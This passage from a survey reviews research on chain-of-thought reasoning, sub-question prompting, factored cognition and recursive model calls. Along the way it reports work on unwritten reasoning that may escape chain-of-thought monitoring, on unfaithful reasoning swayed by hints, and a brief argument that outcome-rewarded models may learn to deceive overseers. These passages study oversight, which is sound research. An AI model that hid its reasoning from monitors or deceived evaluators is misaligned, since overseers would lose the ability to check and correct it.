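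- *Locality.* Once the chain is finished, a shallow circuit can read the answer from the question and the chain at least as accurately as the model can. All the serial work must therefore have happened in the chain.

The proofs assume a fixed number of layers, a context whose length grows no faster than some power of n, and numbers stored with roughly log n bits of precision. They concern what happens as inputs get longer, so they don't establish whether a particular model can solve a particular 20-step problem in one pass. They also don't require the chain to be readable or to be an accurate account of the reasoning.

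The same limit applies to decomposition when the number of calls is fixed. A wrapper that always makes ten calls, each returning an immediate answer, is still a shallow circuit. Overcoming the limit requires the number of dependent steps to grow with the size of the problem, through either longer chains or calls that trigger further calls.

He and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers, using lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements. Models trained to write the result after each rearrangement solved lists of every length, but did no better than guessing when the researchers erased these written steps. Models trained without written steps solved short lists but failed on longer ones, although deeper networks could handle longer lists. Writing fewer steps than there were rearrangements was not enough.

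They also erased the chains of thought that reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters wrote for two collections of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. This is weaker evidence for serial reasoning, because a finished chain often states the answer, which is then erased too. When the researchers kept only the beginning of a chain, the remaining accuracy depended on how often that part already contained the answer. Shuffling the sentences didn't lower accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the whole chain. Nobody knows how many of these problems a model could have learned to solve without writing out its reasoning, and these results can't show it.

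### Several easier choices

Written steps can also help when a single pass would be enough in principle. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat answering a question as choosing one option from many. They argue that the error of a well-trained model follows a power law:

error ∝ m^(2/d) × D^(−1/d),

where m is the number of options, D is the number of training examples, and d is the number of independent ways in which inputs vary. More options mean fewer training examples for each one. They also crowd the options closer together, so smaller differences between inputs change the right answer.

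A chain of n steps with m options at each step can lead to N = mⁿ different answers, but the errors from each step only add up. Leaving out the factor that both methods share, the error of a direct answer scales as N^(2/d), while the chain's error is at most n × m^(2/d).

With d = 4 and 10,000 possible answers, choosing directly gives an error score of √10,000 = 100, while four successive choices among 10 options give 4 × √10, or about 12.6. Steps can also be too small, since 14 choices between two options give about 19.8. The best number of options per step is e^(d/2), here about 7.4. With only four possible answers, choosing directly gives 2 and two yes-or-no choices give 2.8, so writing out the steps would make the model worse.

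The theory makes strong assumptions. It assumes that every question has one correct answer, that each option has the same number of training examples, and that the inputs for each option form a connected region. It also assumes that different chains lead to different answers and that d stays the same from step to step. The power law comes from limits on the error, so real models need not follow it exactly. An image classifier did follow it when Nadgir and colleagues grouped the pictures by meaning, but not when they grouped them at random. The ideal step size is also very sensitive to d. For d = 20, the ideal step would have more than 22,000 options, so the theory is more useful for explaining why steps can help than for deciding how large to make them.

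Nadgir and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B was about a tenth as uncertain about the next token in worked solutions to school mathematics problems as in ordinary text. When it had to give the answer immediately, it was about as uncertain as on ordinary text. This fits the idea that each step is an easier choice than the whole problem, though other explanations of why written steps help would predict it too.

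### How much can models now do without writing?

Models can do much more in a single pass than they could when the gap was first measured. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Models tested earlier solved only problems that would take the student about 6 minutes at most. These times measure difficulty for people, so a 40-minute problem doesn't necessarily have seven times as many steps as a 6-minute one.

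Some of this growth comes from better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model, the version that pretraining produces, has lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Developers already try to lower perplexity, so better unwritten reasoning is partly a by-product of that work.

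Wang and colleagues found that some architectural changes also help. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. If the report is right, OpenAI has used the same general idea that let Zhang and colleagues' small network reuse its look-ups. Repeating the layers a fixed number of times gives a model more depth, but the ceiling theorem still applies.

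Progress has been uneven. In Greenblatt's tests with combinations of unrelated facts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 immediately answered 31% of two-step questions and 7% of three-step questions, outperforming its successor, Opus 4.5. Filler tokens helped Gemini 3 Pro, but this doesn't conflict with the Necessity theorem. Filler lets a model compute more in parallel, which can help on questions with two or three steps, but it can't replace written intermediate results as the number of serial steps grows.

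## How much does it help to prompt a model with sub-questions?

A chain of thought already breaks a problem into steps, which is why the survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) calls it implicit decomposition. With a sub-question prompt, the model explicitly writes or receives each smaller question before answering it. Such prompts are worth the extra work only if they beat an ordinary chain of thought. In 2022 they did so by a wide margin on some tasks, but tests from 2026 show almost no gain in accuracy for models that reason before they answer.

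### Least-to-most prompting

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method that uses one prompt to split a problem into parts and another to solve them in order, with each answer available when solving the next part. Both prompts contain worked examples, and the model needs no extra training. The method's name comes from a teaching technique that gives a student a graded series of prompts.

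The simplest task was to join the last letters of the words in a list. For "worm, jackson, widow, car", the answer is "mnwr", and the model reaches it as follows.

1. The splitting prompt shows how to turn a list into a series of growing lists. From the new list, the model produces "worm, jackson", then "worm, jackson, widow", then all four words.
2. The solving prompt contains two solved examples, followed by "worm, jackson". The model finds the letters "m" and "n" and answers "mn".
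3. The next prompt repeats all this, including the answer "mn", and adds "worm, jackson, widow". The model finds the "w" and answers "mnw".
4. The last prompt adds the full list. The model starts from "mnw", finds the "r" and answers "mnwr".

Later calls see the earlier questions and answers, so the method is not factored decomposition. The chain-of-thought prompt used the same two example lists, but it showed the model how to write out all the last letters and then join them in a single step.

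The example lists had two or three words, while the test lists had four to twelve. Zhou and colleagues tested code-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model, on 500 lists of each length.

| Words in the list | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 6 | 69.2% | 88.4% |
| 8 | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| 10 | 39.8% | 76.4% |
| 12 | 31.8% | 74.0% |

When the model had to answer immediately, it got every list wrong. The least-to-most method's longer prompt does not explain its lead, because a chain-of-thought prompt with eight examples still reached only 38.4% on 12-word lists. The method did need a capable model, since the older code-davinci-001 solved only 0.1% of the 12-word lists with it.

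### Why the joins failed

Zhou and colleagues examined 20 of the remaining failures on 12-word lists. In 19 of them, the model joined the letters incorrectly, usually by dropping one. In an example from a shorter list, the model had "dte", correctly found the next letter, "w", but then gave "dte" again as the joined result. Only one of the 20 failures involved a wrong last letter.

Long lists failed more often because they need more joins. A 12-word list needs 11. If each join had the same independent chance of success and nothing else went wrong, the 74.0% accuracy on 12-word lists would mean that each join succeeded about 97% of the time. The same calculation gives 98% for four-word lists, so a join was nearly as reliable in a long list as in a short one.

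This doesn't explain why joins failed more often than letter look-ups, since a list needs about as many joins as look-ups. A likely reason is that the words were common, while the joined letters rarely form a word. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* that joining letters without a separator can change how the software divides them into tokens, so adding one letter may change more of the model's input than the last character. They put spaces between the letters in some of their experiments to avoid this.

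Chain of thought had the same weakness. In all five chain-of-thought failures that Zhou and colleagues show, the model lists the right letters but makes a mistake when joining them. In one, it joins "n", "e", "s", "n" into "ness". Much of the advantage of least-to-most prompting on this task probably came from replacing one long join with several short ones.

More splitting is not always better, because a model can fail to combine the answers correctly. Suppose a model splits a problem correctly 98% of the time, solves each of two halves 95% of the time and merges them correctly 98% of the time. If the errors are independent and the model never repairs them, its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 0.95² × 0.98, or about 87%. Splitting then helps only if the model would solve the whole problem less than 87% of the time. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues found a similar crossover with Llama 3 70B.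 Their method splits a list into shorter lists, solves those and merges the results. With similar amounts of computation, it began to outperform least-to-most prompting only at some list length between 20 and 50 words.

### When the split is the hard part

The largest gain came on SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands into actions. "Look thrice after jump", for example, becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. In SCAN's length split, the test answers are longer than any in the training set. Zhou and colleagues reached 99.7% accuracy on it with least-to-most prompting and 16.2% with chain of thought. They used 8 examples of splitting commands and 14 of translating them, whereas specialised systems had trained on more than 15,000 examples.

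Joining was also easier on SCAN than in the letters task because the model could write a formula such as "LOOK" * 3, which a script would then expand. The chain-of-thought prompt allowed this too, so it doesn't explain the difference between the methods.

On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, least-to-most prompting raised accuracy only from 60.9% to 62.4%. It helped on problems that needed at least five steps, where accuracy rose from 39.1% to 45.2%, but on two-step problems accuracy fell from 76.7% to 74.5%. (Here the model wrote the sub-questions and their answers in a single text, after one worked example.)

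Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost all the GSM8K problems it had previously failed when a person broke them into sub-questions. They don't find this surprising, because someone who can break a math problem into easy parts has essentially solved it.

For the letters and SCAN, the researchers had found a rule that splits every problem, and the model only had to apply it. One version of the splitting prompt worked on every list they tried. The large gains on these tasks therefore show that the model got better at carrying out a human plan. Each mathematics problem needs its own split, so the model also has to plan, and there the gain was small. The examples also transfer poorly, since showing a model how to split mathematics problems did not teach it to split a question such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

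### Splitting early or late

Other prompts differ in who splits the problem and when.

- *Plan-and-solve* adds an instruction to the question and needs no examples. The version in *Focused Chain-of-Thought* (2025) tells the model to "devise a complete plan" and then carry it out.
- *Self-ask*, which Press and colleagues introduced along with the compositionality gap, has the model write a follow-up question, answer it and decide whether it needs another.
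- *Successive prompting* also produces one sub-question at a time. As *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this approach, the model sees the original problem and all earlier answers each time it writes or answers a sub-question.
- *Decomposed prompting* relies on a split that a person has put in the prompt, and passes each part to a handler for that kind of task. *Framework of Thoughts* (2026) contrasts it with least-to-most prompting, where the model derives the split, and with methods that build a tree by splitting sub-questions again.

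The timing of sub-questions matters when the right one depends on an earlier answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit v.s. Implicit Memory*, use the question "Which city does Alice's husband work in?" The available facts are that her husband is Bob, that Bob leads David's department, and that this department is in New York. The obvious sub-questions are who her husband is and where he works, and nobody could know from the original question alone that they would also need to ask about David.

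When given the facts it needed, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, got 43% of questions with two to six steps right by answering in a single step. It got 52% when it split the question first, and 70% when it reasoned one step at a time, with each step building on the last. The researchers suggest that splitting the question first did worse than reasoning step by step because it relied on the initial question. This result counts against splitting everything in advance, but not against sub-questions that the model writes as it goes.

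### One context or several

In 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues studied what each model call should see by comparing an ordinary chain of thought, sub-questions answered in one context, and factored decomposition.

The experiments used a model with the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four collections. HotpotQA and StrategyQA questions take several steps to answer, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The prompts for all three arrangements used the same 14 example questions.

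| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Average accuracy lost to biased prompts, in points | 11.3 | 16.0 | 3.6 |

With solved examples but no written reasoning, the model got 79.7%. Sub-questions in one context did about as well as chain of thought, since the 0.4-point difference on 1,200 questions could easily be chance. Factored decomposition kept only about a third of the gain from reasoning. On OpenBookQA, it did worse than answering immediately, with 85.7% against 88.0%.

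Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran the experiment mainly to test whether the model's reasoning was faithful, rather than to measure accuracy. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. If a model settles on an answer first and then writes a justification, checking the written steps reveals little about the real process. Researchers can't observe faithfulness directly, so they test whether the answer depends on the written steps.

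In one test, the researchers had the model rewrite a step of its reasoning to include an error, continue from there and answer again. After an ordinary chain of thought, the answer changed less than 10% of the time, which suggests that the model often did not depend on what it had written. It relied much more on its written reasoning when it used sub-questions, especially in factored decomposition.

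A model that corrects a planted mistake will keep its answer and wrongly look unfaithful on this test. The model could also answer most of the questions without any reasoning, so it often didn't need the steps.

The other test added bias to the prompt in one of two ways. In one version, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked for the model's answer. In the other, the right answer to every example question was "A", which might make the model more likely to choose "A". Neither influence appeared in the reasoning that the researchers inspected, so a drop in accuracy meant that something outside the written steps had affected the answer.

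The suggested answers caused nearly all of the drop in scores. They lowered the score for chain of thought by 21.3 points, for sub-questions in one context by 29.1, and for factored decomposition by 9.2. The pattern of "A" answers lowered the scores for the first two methods by less than 3 points each, while the score for factored decomposition rose by 2.1, probably by chance.

Sub-questions in one context beat chain of thought on planted mistakes but did worse on suggested answers. These results are compatible, because if a suggestion influences which sub-questions the model asks or how it answers them, a model that relies more on those steps will be misled more. Written reasoning did not in itself protect the model, since the suggestion lowered its score by only 16.6 points when it answered without reasoning in writing first.

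### What isolation removes

Isolating the sub-questions from the original question shields them from any misleading suggestion in it, but also removes the rest of the question, including context they may need, because the wrapper cannot separate the two. Radhakrishnan and colleagues report that when a sub-question made no sense on its own, the model sometimes repeated it instead of rewording it.

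Their figures allow a rough estimate of when the trade is worthwhile. Subtracting the losses from the ordinary accuracies leaves chain of thought at about 65% when the user suggests a wrong answer, and factored decomposition at about 73%. If a share q of questions comes with a wrong suggestion and the rest come with none, the expected accuracies are

chain of thought: 86.0 − 21.3q

factored decomposition: 81.8 − 9.2q.

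These are equal when q is about 0.35, so isolation would improve accuracy only if more than a third of users suggested a wrong answer. The threshold would be higher if other users suggested right answers, because isolation would also block some of that help. Someone who needs to audit the reasoning might still accept lower accuracy to get steps that have more effect on the answer.

### Tests on newer models

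OpenAI and Anthropic retired the models in these experiments long ago. The closest recent counterpart is *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on 1,433 questions from six collections. The models had to answer from memory.

People checked the sub-questions for every problem, so bad sub-questions could not cause a failure. Each model answered the original question directly, answered all the sub-questions in one call, or answered each sub-question in isolation. The table shows results for six of the models, averaged over the collections with equal weight.

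| Model | Direct accuracy | Change with sub-questions in one call | Change with isolated sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9% | +10.7 points | +14.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.1% | +11.0 | +12.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2% | +11.5 | +11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9% | −3.0 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6% | +0.3 | −3.7 |

The smaller models gained a lot, while the three strongest gained almost nothing or lost accuracy. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models have internalised the necessary reasoning. Missing knowledge also limits how much sub-questions can help. When a strong model's direct answer differed from its answer with sub-questions in one call, they found that both answers were wrong 67% of the time.

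The two most accurate models scored more than 3 points lower when they answered each sub-question in isolation, even with sub-questions that people had checked. One likely reason is that a model can take shortcuts when it sees the full question, but in isolation it has to retrieve each intermediate fact correctly before it can continue. Madhwal and colleagues describe a model that answered a whole question correctly but couldn't supply the intermediate facts.

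Something other than size may explain the difference between the two groups. GPT-5.1 ran at medium reasoning effort, so it reasoned before giving its "direct" answers. In most cases the smaller models did not. The prompts with sub-questions in one call also included examples that the direct prompts lacked. Some of the smaller models' gain may come from writing any steps at all, as they would in an ordinary chain of thought.

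*ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) makes the missing comparison between plan-and-solve and an ordinary step-by-step prompt. It tested eight prompts, including these two and a direct prompt that asked only for the answer, on ten collections of multiple-choice questions. For eight models with no reasoning requested, plan-and-solve raised average accuracy by 4.6 points over the direct prompt and the step-by-step prompt raised it by 4.4, so asking for a plan added only 0.2 points to the gain from asking for reasoning.

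Plan-and-solve prompting made no significant difference on four open-weight models with reasoning switched on, and its average was within about half a point of the direct prompt's. Switching reasoning on added 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 but only 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.

These results don't overturn the older ones on letters and SCAN. Least-to-most prompting helped most when a model had to apply one rule many more times than its examples did, which multiple-choice questions rarely require. On ordinary questions, though, a reasoning model seems to break the problem down as needed without a special prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 are no longer OpenAI's newest models, but nothing in these results suggests that stronger models would need the prompt more.

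### Sub-questions as a check

Sub-questions can still help reveal errors. If a model's direct answer disagrees with the answer it reaches through sub-questions, at least one is wrong. Madhwal and colleagues had models reply "I don't know" in such cases and compared this with asking them "Are you sure?" On one dataset, checking for disagreement caught 90% of Llama 3.3 70B's wrong answers, while asking "Are you sure?" caught 37%.

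On five of the six collections, the better way to detect GPT-5.1's errors was to check whether its direct answer differed from the one it gave when prompted with sub-questions in one call. The methods were scored on both how many errors they caught and how many of their warnings were justified. On the remaining collection, GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer both ways, which this check can't detect. The check also used more than five times as many tokens as a direct answer and needed a good set of sub-questions.

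Faithfulness is still a problem for reasoning models, although recent studies often measure it differently. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models questions with hints, such as a suggested answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. Training method and model family predicted the acknowledgment rate better than model size did.

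This is an improvement on the 2023 model, which never mentioned the hints in the samples that Radhakrishnan and colleagues inspected. But a model can mention a hint and still follow it to a wrong answer. Young put the hint and the question in the same context, so the experiment did not test whether answering sub-questions in isolation would still protect a reasoning model from a misleading hint.

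## What is gained by letting a program or the model call the model as a tool?

Besides passing sub-questions to a model, a wrapper can run loops, store results outside the model's context and send different pieces of a long text to thousands of separate calls. In early systems of this kind, a person wrote the program. In more recent ones, the model decides when to call itself, or even writes the program that makes the calls.

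### Factored cognition

Ought set out to test whether hard thinking can be divided into small, mostly independent tasks for workers who don't know the big picture. Its argument starts with the questions you could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. You could look up facts and do calculations, but you couldn't learn an unfamiliar branch of physics. Ought then imagines that you could delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that you get its answer immediately.

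You could do far more with the help of your copies. If each of your 100 copies had 100 copies of its own, the 10,100 copies could work for about 2,500 hours in total, with none working for more than 15 minutes. Ought asked which tasks, if any, you still couldn't do if you kept adding levels of copies.

The idea was also a plan for training AI. Ought wanted to use machine learning for deliberation, and the only concrete way it knew to do this was to record people taking explicit steps in narrow contexts. A model could learn to imitate those steps, and a program could then apply them repeatedly. This process is central to Iterated Distillation and Amplification, Paul Christiano's approach to making AI systems do what people intend.

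Small steps are also easier to check. Ought distinguishes process-based systems, in which people supervise the reasoning steps, from outcome-based systems, in which they supervise only the final results. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons to prefer supervising the process. First, people can judge the assumptions, evidence and reasoning behind a long-range forecast long before they learn whether it was right. Second, a model rewarded only for results may learn to exploit gaps in people's judgement or to deceive them.

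Reppert and colleagues expected outcome-based training to overtake process supervision unless developers built better tools for supervising process. This has largely happened with reasoning models, whose developers mostly reward them for reaching correct answers.

### Splits designed by people

Reppert and colleagues at Ought tried the approach on questions about scientific papers. A developer starts with a simple split of the task, compares the results with known answers, finds the step that failed, and improves it or splits it further. This raised accuracy from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo in a medical trial, from 53% to 70% at describing how well participants kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about language-processing research.

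For the two medical tasks, the simple split used a program to pick the most relevant paragraph and an OpenAI model from 2022 to answer from that paragraph alone. Most of its errors came from failing to find the right passage. In all 14 trials where it was wrong about whether there had been a placebo, the program had missed the clearest evidence.

The final split asked about every paragraph and combined the answers, which raised accuracy on this yes-or-no question from 71% to 98%. The developers had also added steps that copied their own reasoning, by listing the groups in each trial and checking whether any of them had received a placebo. These steps contributed almost nothing. A simple rule that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94%, although it got only 10% of the descriptions right. (The test of descriptions used just 20 papers, so the improvement from 25% to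 65% means 13 correct descriptions instead of 5.)

Finding the right text was also the main problem with the questions about treatment. When the researchers supplied the right paragraphs, the old answering step's score rose from 53% to 77%. The papers had no information on this point for 79 of the 135 groups of participants, so always answering "not mentioned" would have scored about 59%, better than the simple split.

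More steps did not always help. A better way of choosing paragraphs raised accuracy to 61%, but adding a step to discard unnecessary paragraphs lowered it to 54%. Improving the answering step instead brought the final accuracy to 70%.

These case studies show that a well-designed program can make a model much more useful. They are weaker evidence that dividing up the reasoning helps because, as Reppert and colleagues say, most of the improvement came from making better use of long texts. Current models can read a whole paper at once, so they might gain less from the same splits. People also designed the splits after studying the model's errors, so the model did little of the planning.

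### Errors in nested arithmetic

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested factored cognition on nested arithmetic expressions, such as (2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9, which GPT-3 could rarely solve in a single pass. After seeing ten examples, the model worked from the inside out, rewriting the expression after each operation: (2 + 4 × 8) × 9, then (2 + 32) × 9, then 34 × 9, then 306.

| Nesting depth | Correct, immediate answer | Correct, written steps | Steps with mistakes | Malformed answers |
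|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 66.4% | 33.8% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 39.5% | 59.3% | 25.8% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 17.2% | 79.6% | 46.3% |

Writing out the steps helped at every depth, but errors became more common quickly as depth increased. If each extra level had been as hard as the first, accuracy would have fallen from 66% to 44% and then 29%. It fell further, so the steps themselves were getting harder. The model had to copy the rest of the expression at each step, and many of the malformed answers had unbalanced brackets.

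In this test, the model wrote all its steps in one context. EleutherAI also tried separate calls, on functions that each depended on two values of the previous function. One call listed the values needed for a calculation, further calls found them, and another combined them. With this method, the model got 22.0% right at depth 1, 5.7% at depth 2 and 0.9% at depth 3, compared with 2.8%, 0.6% and 0% when it answered immediately. The prompt may have caused some of the failures, because the published examples contain mistakes such as 4 × 8 + 4 × 11 = 35 + 38.

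Neither method did much better than guessing on multiple-choice word problems. In these problems, the model had to work out which calculation to do, and the worked examples often left out that part of the reasoning.

### Knowledge that nobody asked for

Arithmetic suits isolated workers because each step depends only on a few numbers. One objection to factored cognition is that most understanding does not work this way. People use rough rules, such as that a Python program will behave the same on Windows and Mac. This works because other knowledge comes to mind unprompted when a rule is about to fail. For example, a programmer who notices a file path in the code remembers that the two systems handle paths differently.

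A model called in isolation answers one question and takes no further part. It may have information that would prevent a later mistake, but it never receives the later step, and the caller has no indication that it should consult it again.

One reply is that this is a problem to solve rather than proof that factored cognition is impossible. Another is that people also combine spontaneous ideas with sub-questions. They can choose which sub-question to think about, even though they can't control which ideas occur to them.

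On this view, a good sub-question has a short answer. Someone who thinks about a chess position for an hour may learn many things that are hard to summarise. But if they ask whether a particular move is good, the useful part of the answer may be a single word. Similarly, each team on a large software project needs a brief description of how the other parts behave, and can ignore the code inside them.

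Good ways to split a problem can be hard to find, and people often need to think for a long time before they see one. Splitting can also duplicate work. For example, a team that builds an Android app without seeing the iPhone version has to design everything again. Workers could write down everything they learned and pass it on, but then each worker would have a lot to read, and splitting would save less effort.

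The objection therefore matters most when nobody can predict which facts will be relevant. A system can avoid part of the problem by keeping the whole question in one main context and using isolated calls only for particular jobs.

### Cognitive tools

Ebouky, Bartezzaghi and Rigotti (2025), in *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools*, built a system like this. They took the idea from theories in psychology that explain reasoning as a sequence of a few basic operations. Their model could use four tools, each of which was another call to the same model with a special prompt:

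- *Understand question* identifies the main concepts in the problem and suggests useful theorems or techniques.
- *Recall related* provides similar problems with their answers.
- *Examine answer* looks for mistakes and wrong assumptions in the reasoning so far.
- *Backtracking* finds the step where the reasoning went wrong and suggests alternatives.

The model solves the problem in its main context and determines when to use a tool. When it calls one, the wrapper pauses the model, runs the tool in a separate context and adds the result to the main context.

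Ebouky and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a difficult American high school mathematics competition. The tools raised its accuracy from 26.7% to 43.3%, close to the score of the early reasoning model o1-preview. A later version of the paper reports an increase from 32% to 53%, which puts GPT-4.1 with the tools ahead of o1-preview.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from the tools themselves. On another set of 50 mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B scored 52.8% by itself and between 74.9% and 79.5% with any one of four tools. Since these quite different tools helped about equally, something they had in common may explain much of the gain. For instance, the instructions encouraged the model to reason before answering, and the system allowed it to write code. The benefit also varied between models. The best tool for the small Qwen2.5-7B added only 4.7 points.

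GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model. Reasoning models already learn to check their work and try other approaches within a chain of thought, so they might benefit less from these tools.

### Recursive language models

Cognitive tools give the model a fixed list of operations. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) instead let the model write its own program, which can call a model as often as necessary. They focused mainly on prompts that are too long for a model's context or contain too much relevant detail for it to handle at once.

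1. The wrapper stores the user's prompt as a variable in a Python session. The model sees only a description of it, such as its length and its first few words.
2. The model writes code to inspect the prompt, for example by searching for a word or printing a section. The wrapper runs the code and shows the model a shortened version of the output.
3. The model can also write code that calls a model on pieces of the prompt. A short loop could send each of 5,000 lines to a fresh context, ask what the line is about and save all the answers in a list.
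4. The model writes more code to combine the saved results. It repeats these steps until it stores an answer in a variable called "Final", which the wrapper returns to the user.

With the loop in step 3, a few lines of code can make thousands of calls to the model. Systems in which a model has to write out every sub-task in words can delegate only a few tasks.

Recursion depth is how many levels of model calls the wrapper allows. At depth 0, the model can write code but can't call another model. At depth 1, its code can call ordinary language models. At depth 2, those models have Python sessions of their own and can make further calls.

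Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the calls. In OOLONG, the model must classify nearly every entry in a long list and then answer a question about the totals. In OOLONG-Pairs, it must find all the pairs of entries that meet a condition, and a list of 1,000 entries has almost 500,000 pairs. BrowseComp-Plus questions require evidence from several of 1,000 documents, and CodeQA questions are about large collections of program files.

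| Task | GPT-5 alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| CodeQA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |

The scores are out of 100. For OOLONG-Pairs, they take account of both missing pairs and wrong ones.

GPT-5 scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents did not fit in its context. On OOLONG-Pairs, the prompts had about 32,000 tokens and fit in its 272,000-token context, but GPT-5 couldn't do all the necessary work in one answer. The recursive method was not very expensive, raising the average cost per question from $0.16 for GPT-5 alone to $0.39 at depth 3.

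On OOLONG-Pairs, the model reached more than half of the best score at depth 0, so code and stored results helped a great deal even without sub-calls. Sub-calls help on OOLONG because code can count labels perfectly but can't tell what a sentence is about. Zhang and colleagues found that a model without sub-calls fell back on keyword searches, whereas sub-calls let it classify the entries line by line.

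### When sub-calls lower the score

Sub-calls did not always help. The open-weight model Qwen3-Coder scored 66.0 on CodeQA at depth 0, but 56.0 at depth 1, 54.0 at depth 2 and 44.0 at depth 3. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's frequent syntax errors. At greater depths, the called models also write code, so they can make the same errors.

But CodeQA has only 50 questions, so the drop from 66.0 to 56.0 is five questions. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) repeated several of the experiments with the same models. The table shows how much the score changed in each study when the researchers allowed one level of sub-calls.

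| Model and task | Zhang and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | +4.0 | −5.7 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | +3.3 | −3.7 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | +20.0 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | −10.0 | +6.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | −1.3 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | +4.5 | +6.6 |

The two studies disagree on the direction of the effect in four of the six cases, including the large drop on CodeQA. They agree only on OOLONG, where the model has to judge the meaning of nearly every entry. On tasks that mostly require finding the right passage, there is no good evidence that sub-calls help or harm.

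Alizadeh and colleagues found that the method often did worse than the model alone on prompts shorter than 131,000 tokens.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, found the same with Kimi K2, an open-weight model. On OOLONG texts of up to about 65,000 tokens, it scored 86.6% by itself, 60.0% at depth 1 and 55.0% at depth 2. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0% by itself to 42.1% at depth 1, but this gain is misleading because DeepSeek had already found the answers by itself and had only failed to write them in the required format. Depth 2 never beat depth 1 in Wang's tests, though each result comes from a single run on 20 examples.

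Wang also tested an easy task, finding one piece of information in a long text. On its own, DeepSeek got every answer right and took 3.6 seconds on average. At depth 2, it took 344.5 seconds and got 70% right. In one case, when asked for the "special magic numbers" in the text, the system gave 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of nuclear physics. A model that stops using the text in this way can still give a plausible answer from memory.

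The benefit also depends on how the problem is divided. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on problems made of many interdependent parts. It solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% with calls at depth 1, and 65.6% when the prompt also contained hints about how to divide the problems. On the mathematics problems, it scored 26.0% alone, 5.6% when it could make calls but had to divide the problems itself, and 32.0% with the hints.

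### Choosing between several programs

Alizadeh and colleagues argue that recursion is not the main reason why recursive language models work. They propose a method called self-reflection, in which the model writes eight programs for each question and the wrapper chooses between their answers. It first keeps only the programs that reached the most common answer. It then gives each remaining program the score

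score = L × (ln c₁ + ln c₂ + … + ln c_T),

where L is the number of tokens the model wrote and c₁ to c_T are its stated confidence at each step, as a fraction of 1. The score is never above zero, and the wrapper picks the program whose score is closest to zero. This favours short reasoning and high confidence. A program with three steps at 90% confidence and 1,000 tokens scores about −316, so it beats one with three steps at 95% confidence and 3,000 tokens, which scores about −462.

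| Model and task | One program with sub-calls | Eight programs without sub-calls | Eight programs with sub-calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 59.5 | 74.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | 86.0 | 94.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 59.8 | 59.0 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | 37.1 | 50.1 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 45.7 | 45.9 | 51.8 |

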